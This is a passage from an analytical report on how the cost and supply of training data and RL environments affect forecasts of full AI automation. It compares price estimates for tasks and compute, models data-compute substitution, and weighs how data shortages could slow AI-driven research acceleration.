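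The experiments with text vary the amount of data but not its kind. A random half of a huge dataset still covers nearly every skill in the original. But if one token in 10,000 concerns handling insurance claims and a developer removes exactly those tokens, *D* falls by only 0.01%, and the Chinchilla law implies that almost no extra compute is needed to make up for this. The model may still lose the skill altogether, and its loss would hardly change because it averages over all kinds of text.

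Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment doesn't fill this gap, because the skill was present in both the model and the extra training data. Llama could already solve some of the problems before the extra training, and the 4 billion tokens were all about mathematics.

Tests on unfamiliar environments are more relevant because they show that models can transfer what they learn. But RLVE's training and test environments all contained problems with answers that a computer can check. Solving new puzzles of that kind is weak evidence that a model could work out a particular insurer's unwritten rules.

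Reinforcement learning may also transfer less to other tasks than pre-training does. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that late in pre-training, a model can gain about three bits of information from each token. In reinforcement learning, if the only feedback is success or failure, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt at a long task can take a million tokens. Oxford AIGI suggests that such training therefore produces deep ability in the chosen tasks but little improvement elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, and scoring partial success would provide more information per attempt. If it is right, using more compute on existing environments will do little to automate occupations that have none, which is a further reason to give those occupations a separate delay.

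## The cost of environments and expert data compared with compute

When existing environments don't cover an occupation, developers have to build new ones or pay someone else to. The price matters to a forecast because money spent on data can't pay for compute. How AI companies divide their budgets as prices change is also, in principle, evidence about σ.

### How much compute goes into one task

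A reinforcement learning task consists of an instruction and a grader, the program that scores each attempt. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute AI companies would be spending on each task by August 2026. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it gains if AI companies accept their conclusion and pay more per task. They calculated as follows:

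1. In SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes bugs in real software, an attempt averages about 20,000 tokens. Mechanize was already seeing 100,000 on newer tasks. Epoch AI had found that attempts were getting five times longer each year, which implied 500,000 a year later.
2. Customers paid $15 per million tokens of output from Grok 4, xAI's model. At that price, an attempt of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50.
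3. The model makes 64 attempts at each task, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1 model. That brings the cost to $480 per training run.
4. A company uses each task in about five runs, including research runs, so the total is $2,400.

With the 100,000 tokens typical of August 2025, the total is about $500.

Developers can buy a few hand-made tasks or generate many cheap ones, which tend to be less varied and give the model weaker feedback. Erdil and colleagues argue it makes no sense to spend only $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of compute. They describe data and compute as complementary, and predicted that AI companies would increase spending on both in proportion, reaching a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

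Mechanize is right that expensive compute makes good tasks more valuable. If a better grader makes $2,400 of compute 10% more useful, that grader is worth up to $240, whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ). But complementary inputs don't need similar budgets. A restaurant can't replace salt with more food, yet it spends far less on salt than on food. The right price for a task depends on how much better tasks get as developers pay more, which Mechanize doesn't estimate.

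In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt (2025) gives a lower estimate, which he reached before reading Mechanize's. He puts the compute for a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within his range, so the two estimates differ in the cost per attempt.

In the comments, Greenblatt said that companies also train on many smaller tasks, models often need fewer tokens, and customer prices can easily be three times what the compute costs. Dividing Mechanize's $2,400 by three gives $800, and assuming 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000 reduces it to $160. Greenblatt accepted that the gap would be smaller for the hardest programming tasks.

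Mechanize used the customer price because a chip used for training can't earn money by serving customers. That price is right for a company that could sell all its computing capacity at that rate, but Greenblatt's lower cost is more accurate for a company with idle chips.

Greenblatt also thought Mechanize had overstated what companies would spend on the average environment within a year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. He expected total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on compute for reinforcement learning, because companies already have an industrial process for buying more compute but no equivalent for environments.

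### What environments and experts cost

Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people at AI companies and environment startups, and took the price of a simple website replica from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex programming task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
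| A contract for three months | Often six or seven figures |

Most tasks therefore cost less than the few thousand dollars Mechanize predicted, although the survey came out before the year covered by that prediction had ended. The low end of the range is close to a tenth of Mechanize's figure, which is what Greenblatt expected the average to be. Since the range excludes tasks that AI companies build themselves or generate automatically, the average over all tasks could well be lower.

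Chinese prices are similar. The technology outlet 硅星人, in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), reports that AI companies pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for some records of user behavior. A complete record of someone doing a piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). These prices cover only the recordings, and a developer who wants to use one for reinforcement learning still has to write a grader.

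Tasks for some occupations will cost much more to build. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If one attorney spends an eight-hour day writing a legal task and another spends a day checking it, their time costs $6,400, not including the cost of programming the grader. A forecaster who used the average task price for every occupation would underestimate the cost of tasks in law and medicine.

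Vendors also buy work records that nobody could write to order. 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that the data company Mercor has been looking for startups that have failed or been sold, and offers up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a startup's code, chat logs, emails and recorded meetings. That is about the price of one faithful copy of Slack, and the records show real colleagues working together over months. However, few startups' records would cover the work of a tax office or a hospital.

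### Total spending on data and compute

DePue estimates that spending on data from outside vendors is about $7 billion a year, not counting what AI companies spend collecting data themselves. DePue expects spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require it to roughly double every year for four years. DePue argues that AI companies will have to invest as heavily in data as in compute because the two are equally important, but, as with Mechanize's argument, equal importance doesn't imply equal spending.

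Even the $7 billion may be too high for a full year's spending. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to figures from The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor's often-quoted $2 billion a year is its June revenue multiplied by twelve. If DePue's total includes similarly annualized figures for several fast-growing vendors, actual spending over the past year was lower.

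Some of the money paid to data vendors buys compute. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The salary figure presumably covers only Mercor's own staff, since about two thirds of its revenue goes to contractors.

Figures for compute need even more care, because spending on compute can be confused with total spending on research and development. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. OpenAI's audited accounts, as reported in 钛媒体's *OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*, also show about $19 billion for 2025, but that covers all research and development. On Barber and Denain's figures, compute would be about half of it.

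DePue's $7 billion is 37% of OpenAI's $19 billion for 2026. This ratio greatly overstates the importance of bought data, because the $7 billion comes from all AI companies and the $19 billion from only one. The six largest Chinese AI companies alone spend about $500 million a year at American data-labelling firms, according to Forbes figures in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Counting what companies spend to collect their own data would raise the ratio, but no total for that spending is public.

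Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next twelve months. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore spent about $13.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the twelve months to June 2026. A $1 billion environment budget would be about 7% of that.

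The true ratio of data to training compute spending is probably higher than 7%, because Anthropic's compute bill includes serving customers as well as training, and the $1 billion covers only environments. The $1 billion was also planned spending, so the actual amount may have been different. Still, 7% is closer to Greenblatt's one tenth than to equal spending on data and compute.

The largest published totals for compute cover several years, so they are not directly comparable with $7 billion a year. OpenAI raised its projected compute bill from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

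### What the bill does to a forecast

Davidson's results implied that a tenfold change in the compute required moves full automation by about two years. If developers with a fixed budget spend 10 cents on data for every dollar of compute, they can afford 9% less compute, or 0.04 orders of magnitude, which delays full automation by about a month. If they spend equally on both, as DePue expects, they can afford only half as much compute, and the delay is about seven months.

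Covering most occupations may also be affordable. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, and each needs 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each and ten faithful copies of software products at $300,000 each. The tasks would cost $2 billion and the software $3 billion. The $5 billion total is less than DePue's figure for one year of vendor spending. The number of tasks is invented, but even ten times the total would be only half of what DePue expects companies to spend each year by 2030.

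Prices would rise if developers ordered all this at once, and for some kinds of work nobody will sell the data. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the startup's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality. How quickly spending can produce more data therefore matters more to a forecast than what the data costs. This speed is the growth rate of data in the CES treatment, and it determines the length of each domain's delay in the delay treatment.

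### Environments built by AI

Both the cost and the wait would fall if AI could build the environments. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) shows that in some cases it can, for a few dollars. A coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated environments into faster versions.

The agent translates one component at a time and tests it, then tests how the components work together. It also runs the same actions in the old and new versions to check whether they respond identically. Finally, the researchers train a model in each version and check that it performs equally well in the other. Whenever a test fails, the agent repairs the code.

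The agent's fees came to 5 cents for the video game Pong, 43 cents for an emulator of the Game Boy console, $3.26 for a simulated running robot and $4.98 for a Pokémon card game. Karten and colleagues estimated that a simulator of Pokémon battles cost about $6, extrapolating from 5 of its roughly 30 modules.

These costs aren't comparable with $2,000 for a task in an office job, because in four of the five cases a working environment already existed. For the card game, the researchers took the rules from the web and first built a slower version. The $4.98 covers only translating that version. The costs also leave out the time people spent writing instructions and designing tests.

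The method depends on the tests. The agent failed to get the robot right in 42 rounds when it had only the side-by-side comparison, but needed just five when it also had tests of individual components. An existing version of an environment provides a correct answer for every action, but a developer building an environment for insurance claims has no such version to compare it with. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that environments may need extra engineering if they depend on network connections or physical hardware, or don't respond the same way every time.

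The paper's method saves compute more clearly than it saves on data. The paper reports that running the environment typically takes 50–90% of training time. With its faster versions, this fell to at most 4% when training single agents with 200 million parameters. Large language models take much longer to choose each action, so a faster environment would reduce their training time by a smaller proportion.

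*AutoEnv* (2025) describes a method that starts from a theme instead of existing code. A coding agent turns a structured description of the environment into a program and repairs its errors. The method then checks that the program runs, that it can generate levels, and that different models get plausible results in it. It can also give one set of rules several different appearances. This makes it cheap to produce many environments, but those that differ only in appearance don't each teach a new skill.

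Both methods work best where someone can write the rules down, as in a game. Office software is harder to imitate well. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI to produce buggy website copies that are useless for training. Mechanize's argument also still applies, because even a nearly free environment is expensive if it wastes a company's compute.

Greenblatt expects AI to take over environment building gradually, helping people build mediocre environments well before it can build good ones alone. In September 2025, he guessed that building a good new class of environments takes an engineer a few days. AI might therefore need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he thought was about three years away. The length of tasks AI can complete has since grown faster than many forecasters assumed, so AI may reach that level sooner.

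Forecasts based on recent trends already assume some improvement in environments, so cheaper environments don't necessarily mean an earlier date for full automation. Greenblatt argues that better environments drove much of the progress in 2024 and 2025. He also suspects that better methods for making environments carry over to later models less well than other algorithmic progress does. If so, developers would have to keep rediscovering those methods.

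### What spending shares could reveal

Suppose a company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and data that gives it a certain combined input. Its last dollar then achieves as much on one as on the other. In the CES function, this means that

spending on data / spending on compute = ((1 − α) / α)^σ × (p_D / p_C)^(1 − σ)

where p_D and p_C are the prices of a unit of data and a unit of compute. If data becomes 1% dearer relative to compute, the company buys about σ% less of it relative to compute. Spending on data relative to compute therefore rises by about (1 − σ)%, which is positive only if σ is below 1.

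For example, suppose a company spends $10 on data for every $100 on compute, and the relative price of data doubles.

| σ | Data spending per $100 of compute | Data's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | $20 | 17% |
| 0.5 | $14 | 12% |
| 0.7 | $12 | 11% |
| 1 | $10 | 9% |
| 2 | $5 | 5% |

A researcher who knew both changes could calculate σ as

σ = 1 − (change in log spending ratio) / (change in log price ratio)

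Present figures can't be used to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between data and compute, because it isn't clear whether data is getting more expensive relative to compute. Lawyers at $400 an hour raise the price of data, while coding agents lower it. Effective compute is also getting cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. If data's share of spending rises over the next few years, that would imply σ is below 1 if data became more expensive relative to compute, and above 1 if it became cheaper.

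The right price for data is hard to find because the CES function measures data by the compute it can support, while vendors charge by the task or hour. If the need for data grows with the square root of compute, a training run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the data. At the same price per example, that data costs ten times as much, so its cost per unit of compute falls tenfold.

Changes in quality also make prices hard to compare over time. Mechanize predicted that the price of a task would rise about fivefold while attempts also became five times longer. A longer and more realistic task is a different product, so the higher price doesn't show that data of a given quality became more expensive. Many tasks are also faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked, according to 硅星人. If a vendor fixed such faults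 and doubled its price, its data might still be cheaper for a given level of quality.

The small number of buyers also distorts prices. AI model companies provide about 91% of Mercor's revenue, so a few customers have a lot of bargaining power. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared use. Buyers of exclusive rights therefore pay mostly to keep the environment from competitors, which doesn't improve their own models. Mercor also expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, which could raise the price of data even if data becomes no scarcer.

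The formula also assumes that companies have found the cheapest mix, which they probably haven't. If Greenblatt is right, they spend little on environments partly because they can't expand production quickly. Spending could then rise from $7 billion to $100 billion at any σ, just because companies were catching up to what they already wanted to spend. Chinese AI companies have only recently begun to measure what they gain from each data purchase by training models with and without it, and have blacklisted vendors whose data was poor.

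Finally, developers took most of their early data from the web at almost no cost. Spending more could not have made the web larger, so their low spending on data doesn't show that data was easy to replace. As they run out of free text and start paying experts, data's share of spending will rise from nearly nothing, whatever the value of σ.

A better test would compare companies that pay different prices for compute, much as Whitfill and Wu used differences in costs to study researchers and compute. If σ is below 1, a company with cheap chips should spend a larger share of its budget on data than a competitor with expensive ones, as long as both pay the same for equally good data. The test would require figures for each company's spending on training compute, vendors and its own data collection, which companies don't publish separately.

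## Data needs when AI does AI research

A shortage of data on AI research delays more than AI research, because it also postpones the speed-up from AI improving AI.

### The speed-up that a shortage postpones

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the speed-up from AI doing AI research shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. The *Takeoff speeds report* traces it to two feedback loops. Better software makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can do more research tasks. It also lets developers run more copies of AI on the tasks it can already do. Both add to research, which improves software again. If AI can't learn a research task for lack of data, more effective training runs won't automate that task, and running more copies won't help with it.

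AI starts to help with AI research before takeoff begins. Davidson assumes that research tasks are slightly easier for AI than other tasks, so by the time AI can do 20% of all tasks, it may already do 40% of those in AI and chip research. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates that AI's help before full automation brings full automation forward by about six years compared with Cotra's framework, which left out such help.

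A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much a temporary data shortage delays automation. Suppose effective compute grows by a third of an OOM a year without AI's help, which covers the 4 OOMs in 12 years. With AI's help, suppose growth gets 69% faster with each OOM, which shortens this to 5 years. Now suppose AI can't help until developers have data on research tasks, and then helps as much as its effective compute allows. The table compares this with an equally long wait for bookkeeping data, if compute passes the threshold for bookkeeping at the 20% mark.

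| Wait, counted from the 20% mark | Delay to full automation if research data is missing | Delay if bookkeeping data is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 months | None |
| 4 years | 1.1 years | None |
| 6 years | 2.3 years | 1 year |
| 8 years | 3.7 years | 3 years |

Short waits for research data lengthen takeoff only slightly here, because AI's help is small at first. But a wait for research data adds to any wait in the last domain, whereas waits in other domains overlap. If medical data arrives two years after compute passes the hardest threshold, takeoff lasts 7 years. Adding a six-year wait for research data extends it to 9.3 years.

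On the other hand, research can speed up a lot while data on some research tasks is still missing. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks, Davidson's best guess is that yearly research output rises by a factor between

1 / (1 − f) and 1 / (1 − f)^3

depending on how many copies of AI developers run. At 75% of tasks, this is between 4 and 64. These figures leave out limits on equipment and on compute for experiments, which the full model includes. Even so, a few unlearnable tasks in AI research would do less damage than a few unlearnable tasks in the economy, where they would rule out full automation altogether.

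### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration from such loops self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute.

In their model of recursive self-improvement, data, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms together determine how capable AI is. More capable AI then helps people find better algorithms. Data therefore has no direct effect on research, only an indirect one through what AI can do. Algorithmic progress sustains its own acceleration if

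a + b × c > 1

where each letter is a percentage response to a 1% change:

- *a* is how much faster algorithms improve when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient. It is low if the easy ideas run out.
- *b* is how much faster they improve when AI is 1% more capable.
- *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms are 1% more efficient.

A data shortage lowers *c*. If data and compute are complements, better algorithms achieve less and less as effective compute outgrows the data. With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 1.4 for *c*, the total *a* + *bc* is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If a shortage cuts *c* to 1, the total falls to 0.9 and progress slows unless people add more researchers, compute or data.

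Cunningham and colleagues also give rough numbers for the condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They infer from the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. On these figures, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

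The actual gain seems to be smaller than the condition requires. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025. That works out to 9% per point, or about 60% of the required gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but also that the gain per point has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

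The 15% is probably too low if data stops growing. Developers trained the larger models on more data as well as more compute, so the 7 points reflect both. If the two inputs have equal weight in a CES function and start out balanced, better algorithms alone would add only half as many points, and each point would have to make research 31% more productive. If σ is 0.83 and compute has already grown by 4 OOMs while data has grown by 2, the required gain per point rises to 55%. Both figures assume that better algorithms don't also help AI learn more from the same data. If they do, the required gain stays closer to 15%.

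The effect of a data shortage depends on which skills lack data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and are part of the feedback loop, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy and are not part of it. If data is scarce only for broad capabilities, algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's progress at office work slows down. For example, suppose the total in the condition is 1.2, but each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency also weakens the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The figure for broad capabilities is then 0.9, which is too low for them to accelerate. The full-automation date would depend on how fast developers collect data outside AI research, and faster AI research would help only to the extent that it speeds up this data collection.

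The shortage could also affect only part of AI research. AI can practise most easily on problems where a test is quick and takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster. It gets less practice at designing new architectures, because testing a design takes much longer. Suppose these two kinds of improvement each affect half of the compute a system uses. If AI makes one half ten times as efficient and the other stays the same, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further progress on the first half can never make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A forecaster could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

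When Cunningham and colleagues add revenue from more capable AI to the model, they assume that the flow of new data rises in proportion to output. This assumption suits data that developers can buy more of, such as programming tasks, but it is too optimistic for data that takes time to produce, such as the results of long experiments.

### A warning from four companies

These calculations need numbers that nobody has measured well, as Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates. If σ between labour and compute in AI research is above 1, AI researchers could plausibly set off an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, the chips limit how much research any number of AI researchers can do. An explosion would then require each improvement in algorithms to make further improvements so much easier that human researchers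 could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, 11 of them from DeepMind. They report two main estimates and several checks.

| Data or method | σ, counting all research compute | σ, counting experiments at the scale of the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
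| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu's estimate moved to 0.89, on the other side of 1 from their main estimate, when they changed only how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, which isn't true of this one.

The estimates in the last column have a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its newest models the same in every year of their data, so the estimate of −0.10 reflects how the number of employees changed with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge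 that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The size of the ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Anyone applying the same method to data and compute would have less evidence to use. Headcounts and chip prices are at least roughly known, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. If a precise estimate of σ for data is based on a handful of companies, the first thing to check is how much it changes under different definitions.

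Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), propose experiments that give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, and others that isolate how much software progress comes from data. They also estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the input to AI research. With compute fixed, only the remaining third can grow, which cuts the returns to research about threefold. On that estimate, the returns would be too low for a software intelligence explosion, and software progress would slow down even with plenty of data.

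### Forethought's case that data won't stop an explosion

Forethought expects data to matter most before a software intelligence explosion begins. It says data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, but gives no figure. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but far less data that demonstrates research taste. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task also seems to bring only limited improvement on others. If transfer stays limited, developers may need to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the research process.

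AI companies can collect data on AI research more easily than data from hospitals or banks. They own the workplace, employ the experts and can see where their AI goes wrong, so they don't have to buy access. Some evidence also suggests that research taste can improve without a large, specially collected dataset. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. However, making good individual decisions is easier than directing a research programme for a year.

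Forethought places the start of the explosion at the point where an AI company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. People and AI together would then do far more than either alone, perhaps ten times as much thinking as people do now, because the people could leave execution to AI and focus on priorities. Forethought guesses that this would make software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast.

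The argument then has three parts, the first being that an explosion doesn't need much more data. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same dataset across experiments. Forethought concedes that some improvements only help in larger training runs, and that this could prevent an explosion, but it counts this as a shortage of compute.

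Better data is harder to do without, since it may account for much of the measured algorithmic progress. Developers have improved data mainly by drawing on what people already know or have made. Once AI is better than the best experts, it can't improve by copying them, so it would have to produce better examples than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments in which AI learns to do things the experts can't do themselves.

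Today's AI knows the transformer architecture from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. When AI invents a successor, no such collection will exist. AI could therefore match human researchers on the old techniques and then fall behind them again on its own inventions. A paper about each invention wouldn't be enough while AI learns so much less from each example than people do. Current language models train on 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more text than a person takes in over a lifetime. AI would have to generate a large and varied set of examples for each new technique, which takes compute, or find a better way to learn.

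Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects AI companies to accept it. They could avoid it by sticking to familiar techniques, but would then give up some of the best ideas. Either way, progress is slower than it would be if the new techniques already had a literature.

### Does progress still accelerate?

Forethought answers that data problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would take 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 month from there to superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

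The arithmetic is right if the handicap stays the same. In this example, the handicap at the second step would have to be four times as large as at the first to cancel the acceleration. A smaller increase would cancel a weaker acceleration. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, software progress accelerates by itself if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency. Davidson's figure of 1.25 doublings only just meets that condition. With a fixed stock of chips and AI doing all the research, each doubling of software efficiency would then take 13% less time than the one before. A handicap that grew by 15% with each doubling would cancel this.

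There are two reasons to expect the handicap to grow for a while. More of the human literature will go out of date as new techniques accumulate. AI will also pass the best human examples in some research skills years before others, so it will lose human data to copy from gradually. But the first process ends once the old literature is useless, and the second ends once AI is ahead of people in every research skill. If the handicap builds up to 50% over three doublings of software, Davidson's figure implies that progress would hold roughly steady during those doublings and then start to accelerate. This supports Forethought's conclusion that data would slow the early stages of an explosion without preventing later acceleration.

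Forethought also considers the possibility that data speeds up the explosion. If improving data gets steadily harder as it approaches the level of the best people, recent progress already reflects that growing difficulty. Beyond that level, the difficulty would stop growing, and progress would accelerate more than past trends suggest. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because creating data from nothing seems different in kind from collecting it. But it notes that data is already close to the best human level in many areas. If software progress hasn't slowed there, the effect is probably small.

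A reader who replied to Forethought's essay raised the stronger objection that good research taste goes out of date as the field moves, so AI has to keep acquiring it from the few examples in recent work. The reader therefore saw a good chance that an explosion without more compute is difficult or impossible until AI can learn from about as little data as people do. If so, acceleration can't begin until someone solves that learning problem, and the handicap can't be expressed as a fixed percentage such as 50%.

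Forethought's essay partly answers this objection by suggesting that people would keep doing the parts of research for which data is scarce. That works when AI first matches human researchers. It works less well later, because the same few people would have to direct ever more AI researchers and would need time to understand each new technique. The objection is therefore most serious in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when people can no longer keep up with the AI they manage but AI cannot yet learn as efficiently as they do. Forethought reasonably expects AI companies to put enormous effort into making AI learn more efficiently, but matching people would take a discovery nobody has made.

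Forethought would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long, but it doesn't calculate this figure. For illustration, if data being harder to improve and techniques being unfamiliar each made every step take 50% longer, and the effects multiplied, the explosion would take 2.25 times as long. The two effects could overlap, though, since a learner that needs few examples would reduce both. Twice as long is a sensible middle estimate for someone who takes both problems seriously, but a poor upper limit.

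The exact slowdown factor makes little difference to the full-automation date if the explosion is as short as the 5 months in Forethought's example, since doubling that adds only 5 months. A data shortage that keeps AI from matching human researchers in the first place could delay full automation by years, and Forethought offers the least analysis of that earlier stage.

### AI that builds its own environments

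So far, the supply of data has depended on what people do. If AI builds environments cheaply, the supply also depends on how good AI already is. A forecaster can then no longer use a fixed delay or growth rate for data in the model.

Take the case in which σ is near 0 and data is the bottleneck. Suppose people's work increases data by *h* OOMs a year, and each OOM of progress in AI's combined training input lets AI add another *q* OOMs of data. Progress then settles at

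h / (1 − q)

If data grows by a quarter of an order of magnitude (OOM) a year without help from AI (*h* = 0.25), growing by 4 OOMs takes 16 years. With AI's help, it takes 12 years if *q* is 0.25 and 8 years if *q* is 0.5. In the last case, data grows by half an OOM a year. If compute also grows at that rate, data no longer limits AI progress, and a higher *q* makes no further difference unless compute grows faster too. Nobody has measured *q*, and a forecast with a low σ depends heavily on it.

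Delays change in a similar way. Suppose a domain needs 24 months of environment building at today's pace, and AI doubles the pace every six months. The work then takes about 11.5 months, or 19.5 months if a shortage of research data keeps AI from improving for the first year. The shortage lengthens the delay in this domain and also makes compute reach its threshold later. To capture both effects, a forecaster has to recalculate the remaining work at each step of the simulation, based on what AI can do by then.

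AI research is unusually well suited to using compute to produce data, because AI can test a new training method by training a small model and measuring the result. Each test produces an example to learn from. But when the number of chips is fixed, each test also leaves less compute for running AI researchers. And small tests mostly teach AI what works in small models. An AI company does only a few of its largest training runs each year, so it gets few examples of which ideas work at that scale, however many environments its AI can build.

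## The three treatments compared on one forecast

The forecast in this section is illustrative and counts years from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks (year 0). Full automation needs 4 OOMs more effective compute (Davidson's best guess), and effective compute grows by half an OOM a year.

The growth rate comes from a simplified calculation in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy. At first, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, because developers can still increase the fraction of the world's AI chips used in a single training run. Once they can't raise that fraction, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. The average is about 0.5, so crossing the gap takes eight years. The dates below leave out the speed-up from AI doing AI research.

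### Ignoring data, or adding three years

With no data term, full automation comes in year 4 / 0.5 = 8. If developers need three years to get the data or environments for one task, the date depends on which task it is and when they start.

| Task that needs three years of collection | Calculation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| The last task, if collection starts when compute passes its threshold | 8 + 3 | Year 11 |
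| A task whose threshold compute passes in year 2 | 2 + 3 = 5, which is before year 8 | Year 8 |
| The last task, if collection starts in year 6 | The later of 8 and 6 + 3 | Year 9 |

Starting data collection two years early saves two years, but companies may have too little reason to do it. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, firms ignore how much the data from their work will help others later. When tasks are strong complements, a planner would put more capital than the market does into tasks that are short of data. The model covers data produced as a by-product of work, so it may be too pessimistic about AI companies that collect data on purpose.

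### Letting compute replace data

For the substitution treatment, let compute *C* and data *D* both equal 1 in year 0 and have equal weights. Compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year and data by 0.2, so after *t* years

C = 10^(0.5t) and D = 10^(0.2t)

Full automation comes when the combined input *Y* reaches 10,000.

The 0.2 OOMs a year is an assumed growth rate for the size of the training run that the data can support. If the need for data grows with the square root of compute, the number of useful examples grows by only 0.1 OOMs a year, doubling every three years.

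The date for each value of σ follows from the CES function:

- **σ near 0.** *Y* is the smaller input, which is data. Growing by 4 OOMs at 0.2 a year takes 20 years.
- **σ = 0.5.** *Y* is 2 / (1/C + 1/D). Compute is so far ahead by the end that 1/C hardly matters, so *D* has to reach about 5,000, or 3.7 OOMs. That takes 18.5 years.
- **σ = 1.** *Y* grows at the average of the two rates, 0.35 OOMs a year, and takes 11.4 years.
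- **σ = 2.** *Y* is ((√C + √D) / 2)², so the two square roots have to add up to 200. They do so after about 9.1 years, when √C is about 192 and √D about 8.
- **Unlimited σ.** *Y* is the plain average of *C* and *D*, so they have to add up to 20,000. Nearly all of that is compute, which gets there in year 8.6.

Even with perfect substitution, the equal weights make the date later than year 8. In year 8, compute has grown 10,000-fold but data only 40-fold, so their average is about 5,000, half the required 10,000. Compute therefore has to double once more, which takes 0.6 years. The date would be exactly year 8 if data had no weight or grew as fast as compute.

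### Narrower and wider gaps

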